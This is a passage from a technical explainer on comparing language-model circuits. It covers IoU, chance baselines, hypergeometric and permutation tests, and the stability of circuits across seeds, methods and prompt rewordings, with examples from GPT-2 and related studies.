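| Items in the model | 32,491 | 158 |
| Items in A and in B | 300 and 200 | 60 and 50 |
| Expected shared items | 1.85 | 18.99 |
| Actual shared items | 45 | 22 |
| p-value | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 0.188 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Fewest shared items with p < 0.01 | 7 (IoU 0.014) | 27 (IoU 0.33) |

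The edge overlap has a lower IoU than the node overlap but is much stronger evidence against chance. Random circuits would share 22 or more nodes almost one time in five, so the node overlap could easily be due to chance. The last row shows that a single IoU threshold can't work for both nodes and edges, because an IoU of 0.02 would be significant for these edges, while 0.30 would not be significant for these nodes.

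In the 2024 study described earlier, Hanna and colleagues found that every pair of tasks in GPT-2 small had a node IoU of at least about 0.25. An IoU of 0.25 could be close to chance, depending on the sizes of the circuits. They ran the hypergeometric test on every pair, for nodes and edges separately, and marked the pairs that did not reach p < 0.01.

### Subtracting the overlap expected by chance

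Ecologists have a similar problem when they ask whether two species tend to live in the same places. A species is present on some islands and absent from others, much as a task's circuit includes some edges and leaves out others, and ecologists routinely compare species by their Jaccard similarity, which is the IoU. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived the value to expect when two species are distributed independently. In terms of circuits that contain fractions $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the model's items, it is

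$$E[\text{IoU}] = \frac{p_A \, p_B}{p_A + p_B - p_A \, p_B}$$

The numerator is the share of items expected in both circuits, and the denominator is the share expected in at least one. Subtracting this chance IoU from the observed IoU gives a centred IoU, which is zero on average for independent sets and negative when circuits share less than expected by chance. In the example, the chance IoU is 0.004 for edges and 0.21 for nodes. The centred IoU is 0.095 for edges and 0.04 for nodes, so the correction reverses their order.

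Chance IoU rises with circuit size. For two circuits that each contain a fraction $p$ of the items, the formula simplifies to $p/(2-p)$. The string-editing circuits of Mondorf and colleagues contained between 13% and 39% of the neurons, which gives a chance IoU of 0.07 for two circuits of the smallest size and 0.24 for two of the largest. Most pairs had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30, so chance could account for much of the overlap between the larger circuits, but it does not account for the cluster at 0.36 to 0.42.

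The same calculation gives a much lower chance overlap for edge circuits than for node circuits in the 2025 study. Two random circuits with 3% of the edges each, the average size of the largest edge circuit, would have an IoU of 0.015. The node circuits contained about a quarter of the model, and two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of 0.14. The study's median edge IoU of 0.11 is therefore well above uniform chance, while a node IoU of 0.11 would be below it.

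Chung and colleagues warn that earlier p-values based on the hypergeometric distribution may be inaccurate. The hypergeometric test fixes the number of islands each species occupies, while their model lets it vary at random. For species, that number depends partly on which islands someone happened to survey. A circuit's size is set by a cut-off or a faithfulness target, so holding it fixed seems reasonable. A more serious problem for circuits is that both approaches treat the items as independent.

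The variance printed for that paper's large-sample approximation does not match its proof. Let $q_1$ be the expected share of items in both sets and $q_2$ the expected share in exactly one. The covariance matrix in the proof gives a variance of $q_1 q_2/(q_1+q_2)^3$, divided by the number of items, but the printed result has an extra factor of $1-q_2$. In the node example, this factor would reduce the standard error of the IoU from 0.043 to 0.031 and make chance overlaps look significant too often.

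Chung and colleagues also provide an exact calculation and a bootstrap. The bootstrap resamples the two presence–absence lists separately, which breaks any link between them, and recomputes the similarity each time. They recommend at least five to ten times as many resamples as there are items, which would mean more than 160,000 for the edges of GPT-2 small.

Researchers can also shuffle one of the two lists, which keeps both sizes fixed. *Polymorphisms and Mutational Covariation Associated with Death in a Prospective Cohort*, a study of HIV mutations in Chinese patients, used 2,000 such shuffles alongside Fisher's exact test, which is based on the hypergeometric distribution. Uniform shuffling only approximates the result that the hypergeometric formula gives exactly, but researchers can also restrict the shuffling to test against more realistic baselines that have no simple formula.

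### A random baseline for parameter masks

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, measured a random baseline directly. Their circuits consist of individual parameters inside GPT-2's components. For each of several classification datasets, they trained a mask that kept 5% of the parameters while preserving the model's predictions. One dataset contained true and false statements such as "A cat is a kind of animal", some tested determiner-noun agreement, and others concerned traits such as risk aversion.

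A random 5% mask contained 5% of each task circuit, to within 0.03 percentage points, while circuits for different tasks shared 13% to 18% of their parameters. These percentages measure containment, so they aren't directly comparable with the IoU values in other papers. Because the circuits are equal in size, the percentages convert to an IoU of 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.026 for random masks.

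Ge and colleagues also made circuits with 50% of the parameters for three of the tasks. These shared 58% to 61%, against a baseline of 50%. Dividing by the baseline shows more sharing among the 5% circuits, whose overlap is 2.6 to 3.6 times what chance predicts, compared with about 1.2 times for the 50% circuits. The order reverses if the excess over chance is measured as a share of the largest excess possible, which gives 8% to 14% for the 5% circuits and 16% to 22% for the 50% circuits. Both corrections are valid, which is a good reason to report the baseline next to the raw overlap so that readers can choose.

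The 5% baseline assumes that training is equally likely to keep any parameter, and it wasn't. In the two circuits that Ge and colleagues broke down by component, the mask kept about 4% of the parameters in attention layers, 5% of those in MLP blocks and 37% of those in LayerNorm, the operation that rescales activations between components. (The paper describes these figures as each type's share of the circuit. But they don't add up to 100%, and LayerNorm has fewer than 40,000 of GPT-2's more than 100 million parameters, so they must be the share of each type that the mask kept.)

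Two random masks with this preference would share 37% of their LayerNorm parameters. But there are so few of these parameters that the overall baseline stays at about 5%, so the preference can't explain the observed overlap. A preference for certain layers, or for parameters with large values, might explain some of it, and a uniform baseline can't rule that out.

### Why uniform random circuits are too easy to beat

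A set of edges drawn uniformly at random could rarely work as a circuit. Only 157 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges lead into the output. A random set of 300 edges contains one or two of these on average, and 23% of such sets contain none and so couldn't affect the model's answer. Random edges are also spread over far more nodes: 300 of them would touch about 154 of the 158 nodes, while the 300 edges of circuit A touch 60.

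Real circuits are concentrated in certain parts of the model, partly for reasons unrelated to the particular task. Every circuit must run from input to output. If A and B each had 30 edges into the output, they would share nearly six of these by chance, three times what the uniform test predicts for the whole model. Circuits also favour MLP blocks, as the "MLP backbone" shows. The edges from a node into the query, key and value inputs of one head are likely to enter a circuit together, so three shared edges may be a single coincidence.

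The scoring method can also favor the same components on every task, because attribution scores scale with the change in a component's output, and some components' outputs change a lot on every input. Hanna and colleagues raise a related objection to studies that pick neurons by differences in activation, since some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Attribution reduces this problem by taking the slope into account, but it may not remove it.

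Hanna and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that whether the overlaps are significant depends on how one models a random baseline circuit. Nearly all the overlaps they found were significantly above chance when the baseline used uniformly random edges. This shows that circuits in one model are not independent random sets of edges, as one would expect, but it gives little reason to think that any particular pair of tasks shares a mechanism.

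### Stricter baselines

A better baseline keeps the features that circuits share regardless of task and randomises the rest. One simple version matches the type of component. Suppose, as before, that A and B both contain the input, the output and all 12 MLP blocks. A matched random circuit would also contain these 14 nodes, and would differ from the real one only in its attention heads. A has 46 of the 144 heads and B has 36, so random circuits of the same sizes would share 11.5 heads on average. A and B share 8, and random circuits would share at least that many 95% of the time. The node overlap is therefore slightly lower than chance under this baseline, although it was slightly higher under the earlier one.

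For edges, one can sort the model's connections into groups by the type and layer of the nodes at each end. The random circuit keeps the real circuit's number of edges in each group and draws them at random within it. If A has $n_g$ of the $N_g$ edges in group $g$ and B has $K_g$, the expected overlap is

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g K_g}{N_g}$$

Small groups that are overrepresented in both circuits can make up most of this sum. In GPT-2 small, only 91 edges connect the input, the MLP blocks and the output to one another. Suppose 60 of A's 300 edges and 50 of B's 200 are among those 91. Splitting the edges into two groups, these 91 and all others, then raises the expected overlap from 1.85 edges to 34. The 45 shared edges still exceed it, but the p-value rises from about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁹ to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the centred IoU falls from 0.095 to 0.026.

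There is some evidence that the MLP backbone doesn't explain all of the overlap between circuits in real models. Excluding it hardly lowered the median edge IoU in the 2025 study. The remaining overlap could still come from other features that all circuits share, such as a reliance on the same few attention heads.

Another baseline uses connected random circuits. One starts at the output and repeatedly adds a random edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, until the circuit has the right number of edges. This is the greedy search from the 2024 paper with random choices in place of scores, so one would again have to prune nodes that receive nothing from the input. These circuits probably still spread their edges over more nodes than real ones do, because each step is likely to add a new node.

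Preserving degrees avoids the scattering. A node's degree is the number of edges it has in the circuit, and some nodes, called hubs, have many. To randomise A, one picks two of its edges, $u \to v$ and $x \to y$, and replaces them with $u \to y$ and $x \to v$. The swap is allowed only if the model has both new edges and the circuit doesn't already contain them. After many such swaps, each node has as many incoming and outgoing edges as before, but they connect it to different nodes. The circuit's nodes stay the same, so this baseline tests only whether A and B share more edges than their hubs would produce by chance.

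Another test takes the node overlap as given and looks only at the edges between shared nodes. If the eight shared heads in the example lie in eight different layers, centred on the middle of the model, there are 391 possible edges among the 22 shared nodes. Suppose that these include 110 of A's edges and 90 of B's. If each circuit's edges were drawn at random from the 391, the two circuits would share about 25. Sharing 45 would mean that they connect their shared nodes more similarly than the node overlap alone can explain.

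A baseline can be too strict. If each group in the matched test contained only one edge, the expected overlap would equal the observed overlap, and no pair of circuits could pass. Even moderate matching can hide real sharing. Two tasks that both copy a name from the prompt may use the same late layers because they share a mechanism, but a baseline matched by layer includes that agreement in the expected overlap. Researchers therefore have to decide which similarities they want to explain before they choose what to hold fixed.

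An alternative baseline comes from running the extraction method on a control task with the same prompts but a meaningless metric, such as the difference between the logits of two random words. The resulting circuits would reflect any bias the method has towards certain components, so overlap with them would be hard to attribute to the original task. But the model may not behave consistently on the control task, so these circuits might be mostly noise and understate what two real tasks share.

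### Permuting task labels

When a study compares many tasks, it can use the other tasks as the baseline. The typical question is whether tasks of one kind overlap more with each other than with tasks of another kind. Hanna and colleagues' 2025 study has ten main tasks, five that concern the form of language, such as agreement, and five that call on abilities such as reasoning or factual recall. A permutation test for such a design works as follows:

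1. Compute the IoU of every pair of circuits.
2. Take the mean IoU of pairs within a group and subtract the mean IoU of pairs that straddle the groups.
3. Shuffle the group labels among the tasks, leaving the circuits and their IoU values alone, and compute the difference again.
4. Repeat this for many shuffles, or for all possible ones. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

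Ten tasks split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so one can check them all, and the p-value can't be lower than 1/126, or about 0.008. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) sorts 46 tasks into four cognitive domains. These tasks have far too many possible groupings to list, so one would draw a large random sample of groupings.

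The test should shuffle task labels rather than pair labels. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, but each task is in nine of them, so one unusually large circuit affects nine overlap values. A t-test that treats the 45 values as independent will tend to exaggerate the evidence. Shuffling task labels keeps each circuit's nine values together.

This test avoids most of the problems with random circuits because it uses only real circuits. If all tasks use the same MLP backbone, overlap rises both within and between groups, so the difference between the two hardly changes. But the test doesn't show why one group's circuits are alike. If one group has small circuits and the other has large ones, pairs within a group will be closer in size, which raises the highest IoU they can reach. Tasks in a group may also have similar prompts. Researchers need to check both possibilities before attributing a significant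 result to shared mechanisms.

For a single pair of tasks, one can instead shuffle the task labels of the individual examples. This means pooling the examples of both tasks, splitting them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and extracting a circuit from each. Repeating this shows how much two circuits overlap when they come from the same mixture of examples. If the real circuits overlap less than nearly all of the shuffled pairs, the task label makes a difference. This test starts from the assumption that the label makes no difference, whereas the hypergeometric test assumes that the circuits are unrelated. A pair of tasks can easily violate both assumptions, with an overlap well above that of random sets and well below that of mixed examples.

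### Many pairs and very small p-values

Testing every pair of tasks also makes false positives more likely. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, and if all of them overlapped only by chance, about two would still pass a threshold of p < 0.05. Even at p < 0.01, there would be a 36% probability of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. Papers often compare several models, or both nodes and edges, which multiplies the number of tests.

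The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, each must reach p < 0.0011 to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results called significant, is less strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/45. The pair with that p-value and all pairs ranked before it count as significant.

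A p-value of 10⁻⁴⁹ remains significant under either correction. The corrections matter for node overlaps and for the stricter baselines, where p-values are larger. A simulated baseline with $B$ random circuits cannot give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$, so it needs at least 899 circuits for any pair to pass the Bonferroni threshold.

Corrections also don't prevent a trivial overlap from having a very small p-value. In the example, seven shared edges would be significant at p < 0.01, even though 293 of A's 300 edges and 193 of B's 200 would be unshared. The problem gets worse as the units get smaller and more numerous. GPT-2 has so many parameters that an overlap of 5.1% between two of Ge and colleagues' 5% masks would be about ten standard deviations above chance, yet too small to suggest a shared mechanism.

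Nearly all the edge overlaps in the 2025 study were significant, but they varied widely in size. The average IoU among three tasks that involve keeping track of a described situation (IOI, naming the colour of a listed object and recalling which object is in which box) was 0.27, compared with a median of 0.11 for all pairs. The IoU between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which Hanna and colleagues consider nearly the same task, was 0.43. These differences from the median are more informative about which tasks are alike than the p-values are.

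## How much two circuits for the same task overlap

The overlap expected by chance gives a lower reference point, and the overlap between two circuits for the same task gives an upper one. The upper one is usually below an IoU of 1, because researchers who extract a circuit twice, from different examples or with a different random seed, rarely get the same edges.

Suppose the circuits for two tasks are the same size and have an IoU of 0.4, so they share 57% of their edges. If repeated extractions for either task have an IoU of 0.9 (95% of edges shared), the two tasks clearly differ. But if repeated extractions have an IoU of only 0.45 (62% shared), the two tasks' circuits are nearly as similar as two circuits for the same task.

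### Repeating the extraction

The cheapest way to measure same-task overlap is to split the data:

1. Divide each task's prompts at random into two halves, A1 and A2 for one task and B1 and B2 for the other.
2. Extract a circuit from each half with the same method, unit and cut-off.
3. Compute the same-task overlap from the pairs A1–A2 and B1–B2.
4. Compute the cross-task overlap as the average over the four mixed pairs, such as A1–B2.
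5. Repeat with new splits and average the results.

Cross-task overlap should also be measured between circuits found on half the prompts each. Scores averaged over fewer prompts are noisier, so half-data circuits tend to overlap less than full-data circuits do. Comparing full-data overlap across tasks with half-data overlap within a task would make the tasks look more alike than they are.

One can then place the cross-task overlap on a scale that runs from chance to same-task overlap:

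$$\frac{\text{IoU}_{\text{cross}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{chance}}}{\text{IoU}_{\text{same}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{chance}}}$$

For circuits with 5% of the edges, the chance IoU is 0.026. To adjust for chance, subtract this from the cross-task and same-task IoUs, then divide the cross-task result by the same-task result. For a cross-task IoU of 0.4, this ratio is 0.43 if the same-task IoU is 0.9, and 0.88 if it is 0.45. The ratio is only a rough guide, and it becomes unstable when the same-task IoU is close to chance.

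Split halves share their templates, so comparing them measures only the noise from sampling examples. Two tasks usually differ in wording too, and measuring that effect requires rewording the prompts of a single task and extracting the circuit again. New random seeds matter for methods that learn a mask, such as the one Mondorf and colleagues used on string editing, but not for EAP or EAP-IG, which give the same scores every time on the same data. Repeating the extraction with a second method shows how much the result depends on the choice of method.

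Circuits from two halves of a dataset can agree well even if the model uses more than one mechanism for the task. If the dataset mixes two kinds of example, each half contains both kinds, and its circuit will combine the mechanisms for both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this with deliberate mixtures. One contained 300 addition prompts and 300 entity-binding prompts, which list the objects in several boxes and then ask what one of the boxes contains. The circuit that EAP-IG found for this mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits found for each task separately failed on the other task, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scoring 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 98% were also in at least one of the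 separate circuits.

### Rewording the prompts

The same researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and completing a repeated sequence. They compared variants that differ in one respect, such as the number of people mentioned, the phrasing of the question, or using "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did badly on.

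The 21 average IoUs that *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports range from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the model, the task and the kind of change. The lowest was for replacing names with letters in GPT-2 small, and the highest was for varying the number of items in entity binding in Llama. Circuits from two halves of a single variant's data had an IoU of 0.58. Split-half overlap surely varies between models and tasks, but if 0.58 is typical, many changes of wording reduce overlap only slightly, since 14 of the averages are at least 0.50. The other seven lie between 0.30 and 0.46, so with this method a cross-task IoU of 0.4 is within the range that rewording alone can produce.

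Circuits overlapped more when the task variants were more similar. In one set of entity-binding variants, the prompt always listed eight items and only the position of the requested item changed. In Qwen, the circuits for neighbouring positions had an IoU of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and last positions.

The researchers also ran each circuit in a pair on the other variant's prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither. The median IoU was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for one and 0.45 for neither, so overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit would work on another variant.

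Two pairs of circuits in Llama show that overlap can be misleading. The circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an IoU of only 0.36, yet each did as well on the other's task as that task's own circuit. The circuits for IOI with three people and for IOI with an extra filler sentence had a higher IoU, 0.47, but neither worked on the other's task.

The seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions are the researchers' strongest evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms, but some of these failures are slight. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.96 on prompts about the third. This counts as a failure because the third item's own circuit scored 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to the full model's performance of 1. Two other pairs include a failed transfer with a faithfulness above 0.9. Replacing names with letters is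 stronger evidence, because transfer failed in both directions in all three models and the IoU was between 0.30 and 0.39.

### Changing how common the words are

Researchers can also keep the task and format fixed and vary only the words. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must produce D. They sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three independently drawn sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

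The models appear to copy rare and common words in the same way, although the circuits for different word-frequency bands had different edges and those for rare words were consistently larger. Circuits from repeated draws within a band also differed from one another, and edges that appeared in only one band's circuits helped on the other bands too. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable.

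Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". They suggest that models have redundant edges and that ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, has to keep some of these and drop others. Small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps. Two circuits may therefore differ in their edges even though the model performs the same computation on both sets of words.

A finding of no difference is informative only if the tests could have detected one. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules: one cue signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit analysis detected differences in both structure and function in those models. For the copying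 task itself, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy on a circuit's own band, depending on the model. The study could have missed smaller advantages, and it did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement had similar results in all five models.

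The result depends on testing exactly the edges that ACDC selected. A looser test, which keeps every outgoing edge from each selected edge's source node, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This test treats two circuits with the same source nodes as identical even if their edges differ, so it can't show whether those edges are interchangeable.

### Changing the seed or the method

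Same-task overlap can be much lower with methods that learn a mask. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied one such method, DiscoGP, to GPT-2 small. DiscoGP looks for a subgraph, which they call a sheaf, that can do the task with every other edge set to zero. They judged each sheaf by its accuracy, the share of prompts on which it scores the right answer above a particular wrong one.

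Two DiscoGP runs that differed only in their random seed had an IoU of 0.19 to 0.26 across IOI, several grammar tasks and a task on completing Python documentation. All of these circuits were at least 97% accurate. A cross-task IoU of 0.2 would therefore be about as high as the IoU between two DiscoGP circuits for the same task. For top-5% EAP-IG circuits, it would be about a third of the split-half overlap.

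The training objective also affects how well repeated runs agree. Chen and colleagues tried another mask-learning method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. The lowest IoU between any two runs on IOI was 0.34 when the circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, and 0.06 when it only had to get the answer right. They attribute the higher agreement to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. Another possible reason is that a circuit has more ways to rank one name above another than to reproduce everything the model predicts.

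ACDC has no random seed, but its result depends on the arbitrary order in which it examines the heads of each layer. Across runs that differed only in this order, the IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges, about half of a typical circuit, appeared in every run.

Using a different method to find a circuit can change it more than using a different task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in the attribution score with a signal designed to conserve attribution from one layer to the next. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 examples. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an IoU of 0.56.

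The difference comes at least partly from the kinds of component that each method tends to select. In the two Gemma-2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the nodes in EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Each model has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, and only 26 of these are MLP blocks. Two circuits of 23 MLP blocks each must therefore share at least 20, which gives an IoU of at least 0.77 whatever the tasks are. Much of the 0.56 may therefore come from EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks.

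For MLP neurons, the two methods' circuits had an IoU of 0.16, which is lower than the 0.23 for heads and blocks but a much larger multiple of the overlap expected by chance. A typical task's EAP-IG circuit covered 3.9% of the neurons in each example's top 10%. Each neuron in the task circuit had to appear in at least half of the examples, so the circuit contained at most 0.8% of all neurons. Two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of 0.004. For heads and blocks, the same reasoning gives a chance IoU of roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

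The right upper reference for the 0.56 would be the overlap between two EAP-IG circuits for the same task, not the 0.23, because the 0.56 comes from one method and the 0.23 compares two. In a related measurement, Li and Subramani found that, in the typical case, 88.6% of the heads and blocks in a single example's EAP-IG circuit were also in the task's circuit, which suggests that circuits are stable at the level of heads and blocks. The low figure for neurons doesn't show that their task circuits are unstable, because a single example's circuit can differ a great deal from the task's circuit even if two sets of 500 examples would produce nearly the same task circuit.

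### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

Repeated runs may agree because the model has only one mechanism for the task, or because the search keeps finding the same one of several. To distinguish these possibilities, Chen and colleagues first found one circuit for a task and then searched for a second while penalising the first one's edges. DiscoGP learns a number $l_e$ for each edge, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a value between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. If $R$ is the first circuit and $E$ is the set of all edges, the penalty is

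$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

The search minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and three other terms:

$$\text{fidelity} + a \cdot \text{sparsity} + b \cdot \text{completeness} + c \cdot \text{overlap}$$

The fidelity term rewards circuits that do the task, the sparsity term rewards circuits with few edges, and the completeness term rewards circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much the other terms count relative to fidelity.

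The two circuits found for IOI had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96. Both picked the right name on every prompt. For this pair and two others from the same paper, the table compares the number of shared edges with the number expected if the edges were random.

| Pair of IOI circuits | Edges | Shared | Expected by chance | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds, no penalty | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 | 0.185 |
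| First two runs of a series with the penalty | 918 and 949 | 213 | 27 | 0.129 |
| The pair described above | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 | 0.041 |

The pair with an IoU of 0.041 is probably an extreme case. Neither of its circuits is among the 20 penalised runs in the paper's appendix, where the largest circuit has 1,134 edges and the circuits from the first two runs overlap three times as much. The paper's penalised pairs on the other tasks had IoUs of 0.05 to 0.11. Results were similar in a second model, Pythia-160M, although its IOI circuits were only about 80% accurate.

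The IoU of 0.041 is small but about twice the level expected by chance, although Chen and colleagues call it "close to the overlap expected by chance". The expected number of shared edges is 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491, or about 46, which gives an IoU of 0.019. The observed overlap is more than seven standard deviations above chance under the hypergeometric test, but the excess is only 50 edges, about 4% of either circuit, and a stricter baseline might remove some of it.

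The two circuits share a much larger fraction of their nodes than of their edges. Their node IoU is 0.64, but they contain 68% and 73% of all nodes, and random sets of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.54. The penalty applied only to edges, and the search evidently reduced it by connecting many of the same heads and MLP blocks in different ways.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models don't have a unique or nearly unique mechanism for each task. Their pair of circuits shows that a model can contain two very different sets of edges that are each sufficient for IOI. But because they penalised overlap, the pair doesn't show that ordinary extraction picks edges arbitrarily. Without the penalty, circuits from two seeds shared 292 edges, 11 times as many as expected by chance.

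Twenty unpenalised runs also provide evidence that the choice of edges isn't arbitrary. Together they used 6,560 different edges, while random circuits of the same sizes would have used about 15,000. Twenty edges appeared in every run, and random circuits would have had none in common. Chen and colleagues emphasise that those 20 edges are only 0.3% of the 6,560, and infer that the runs do not converge on a common core. However, the intersection of 20 sets can be almost empty even when each pair overlaps well, so 0.3% isn't comparable with the IoU of two circuits.

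The edges that the runs share also matter more than their number suggests. In the penalised series, 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, and those 11 alone reached over 90% accuracy on IOI. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly found that the shared edges accounted for nearly all of the performance. A penalty that treats every edge alike can lower the overlap most easily by replacing edges that matter little, and it seems to have left the most useful ones in place.

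The two low-overlap circuits may also not be separate working routes. Chen and colleagues say such circuits are both active in normal operation. When they removed the first circuit's edges from the model, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained, along with most of the rest of the model, yet accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or cutting the first circuit disrupts the second.

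Three of the 11 common edges form a chain that by themselves get 86.7% of IOI prompts right. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. Removing any one of these edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%.

The three-edge chain probably succeeds by a shortcut. All other edges are set to zero, so the query and key of head 10.7 receive nothing from the prompt. The head therefore can't attend to one name more than another and has to average over the whole prompt. But the wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so the head can still separate them, for example by lowering each name's score in proportion to how often it occurs. A subgraph can thus have high accuracy without doing the task the way the full model does, and some of the alternatives that a penalised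 search finds may be shortcuts of this kind.

When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges, DiscoGP could no longer find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It did find good circuits once they split the prompts by the order of the names. They take this to show that the three edges are dispensable, but splitting the prompts also makes the task easier. In prompts like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the bag to", the right name always comes first, so a circuit that copies the first name would always be right. The new circuits may avoid the three edges because they no longer need to identify which name was repeated.

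The paper also offers a proof that low-overlap alternatives exist, but its experiments are better evidence. By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more possible circuits than distinguishable effects on the output, some circuits must have nearly the same effect. The number of distinguishable effects, however, grows rapidly with the number of prompts. The proof counts one edge per head and MLP block, or 156 in GPT-2 small, so there are at most $2^{156}$ possible circuits. Even if the output for each prompt could take only two distinguishable values, 157 prompts would allow more effects than there are circuits, and the proof would guarantee nothing. The proof also shows only that two circuits act alike, and it assumes that they are faithful.

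These findings make a low IoU between two tasks' circuits weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because a single task can have two sufficient circuits with an IoU of 0.04. They cast less doubt on a high IoU as evidence of shared mechanisms, because redundancy gives two searches more ways to find different edges, but no obvious reason to find the same ones. Researchers could also use the penalty to compare tasks directly. After finding a circuit for task A, they would search for a second circuit for A and a circuit for task B, penalising the first circuit's edges in both searches. If B's circuit can't avoid those edges any better than A's second circuit can, that would be evidence that both tasks need the same edges.

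## Checking whether shared attention heads do the same job

Two circuits can overlap far more than would be expected by chance even if their shared heads do different jobs in the two tasks. To rule that out, researchers must examine what each head reads, what it writes and which later components respond to it. Merullo and colleagues did this for two whole circuits in 2023, and several later studies use their design.

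They started with IOI because Kevin Wang and colleagues had mapped its circuit by hand in GPT-2 Small the year before. Their second task was Colored Objects. Each prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Small did badly on this task, so they moved to GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads in 24 layers. It always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

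They picked Colored Objects because the strategy for solving it looked similar to the one the IOI circuit uses. The overlap they found is therefore weak evidence of how much of their circuits two typical tasks share.

### Path patching

Merullo and colleagues found both circuits with path patching, which measures the direct effect of one component on another by freezing the heads in between. If we only changed a head's output and observed the answer, we couldn't tell whether the head affected the answer directly or through a later head.

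The method needs two prompts with different answers. In prompt A, Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert gives away a ring, so the next word should be "Matthew". In prompt B, Matthew gives away the ring, so it should be "Robert". There are four runs:

1. Run the model on A and save every activation.
2. Run it on B and save every activation.
3. Run it on B again, but give one head (the sender) its output from A. Hold the later heads at their values from B, except for one or more chosen receivers. Save what the receivers now compute.
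4. Run it on B once more with those saved values in the receivers, let everything after them proceed normally, and measure the change in the logit difference between the two names.

A receiver can be just one of a head's inputs, such as its query input. The edge patching described earlier is the same operation with one sender and one receiver.

Researchers work backwards from the answer. They first take the output scores as the receiver, which identifies the heads that directly affect the answer. They then take the query inputs of those heads as the receivers, which identifies the earlier heads that influence where the first group attends, and so on. Merullo and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute throughout, so an effect counts as direct even if it passes through an MLP block, and their two circuits contain only attention heads.

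### Two algorithms with most of their heads in common

In both tasks, GPT-2 Medium detects a repeated word and uses the repetition to decide which earlier word to copy.

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice | Largely the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs in both the list and the question |
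| Inform the final position | Three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from "Robert" | Three content gatherer heads carry over which object the question is about |
| Produce the answer | Mover heads copy the remaining name, and a negative mover head lowers the score of "Robert" | Largely the same mover heads copy a colour |

Duplicate-token heads attend from a word to its earlier occurrence, and induction heads attend to whatever followed that occurrence. The IOI and Colored Objects algorithms differ mainly in the middle step. The repeated word is the one to avoid in IOI, but it points to the right answer in Colored Objects.

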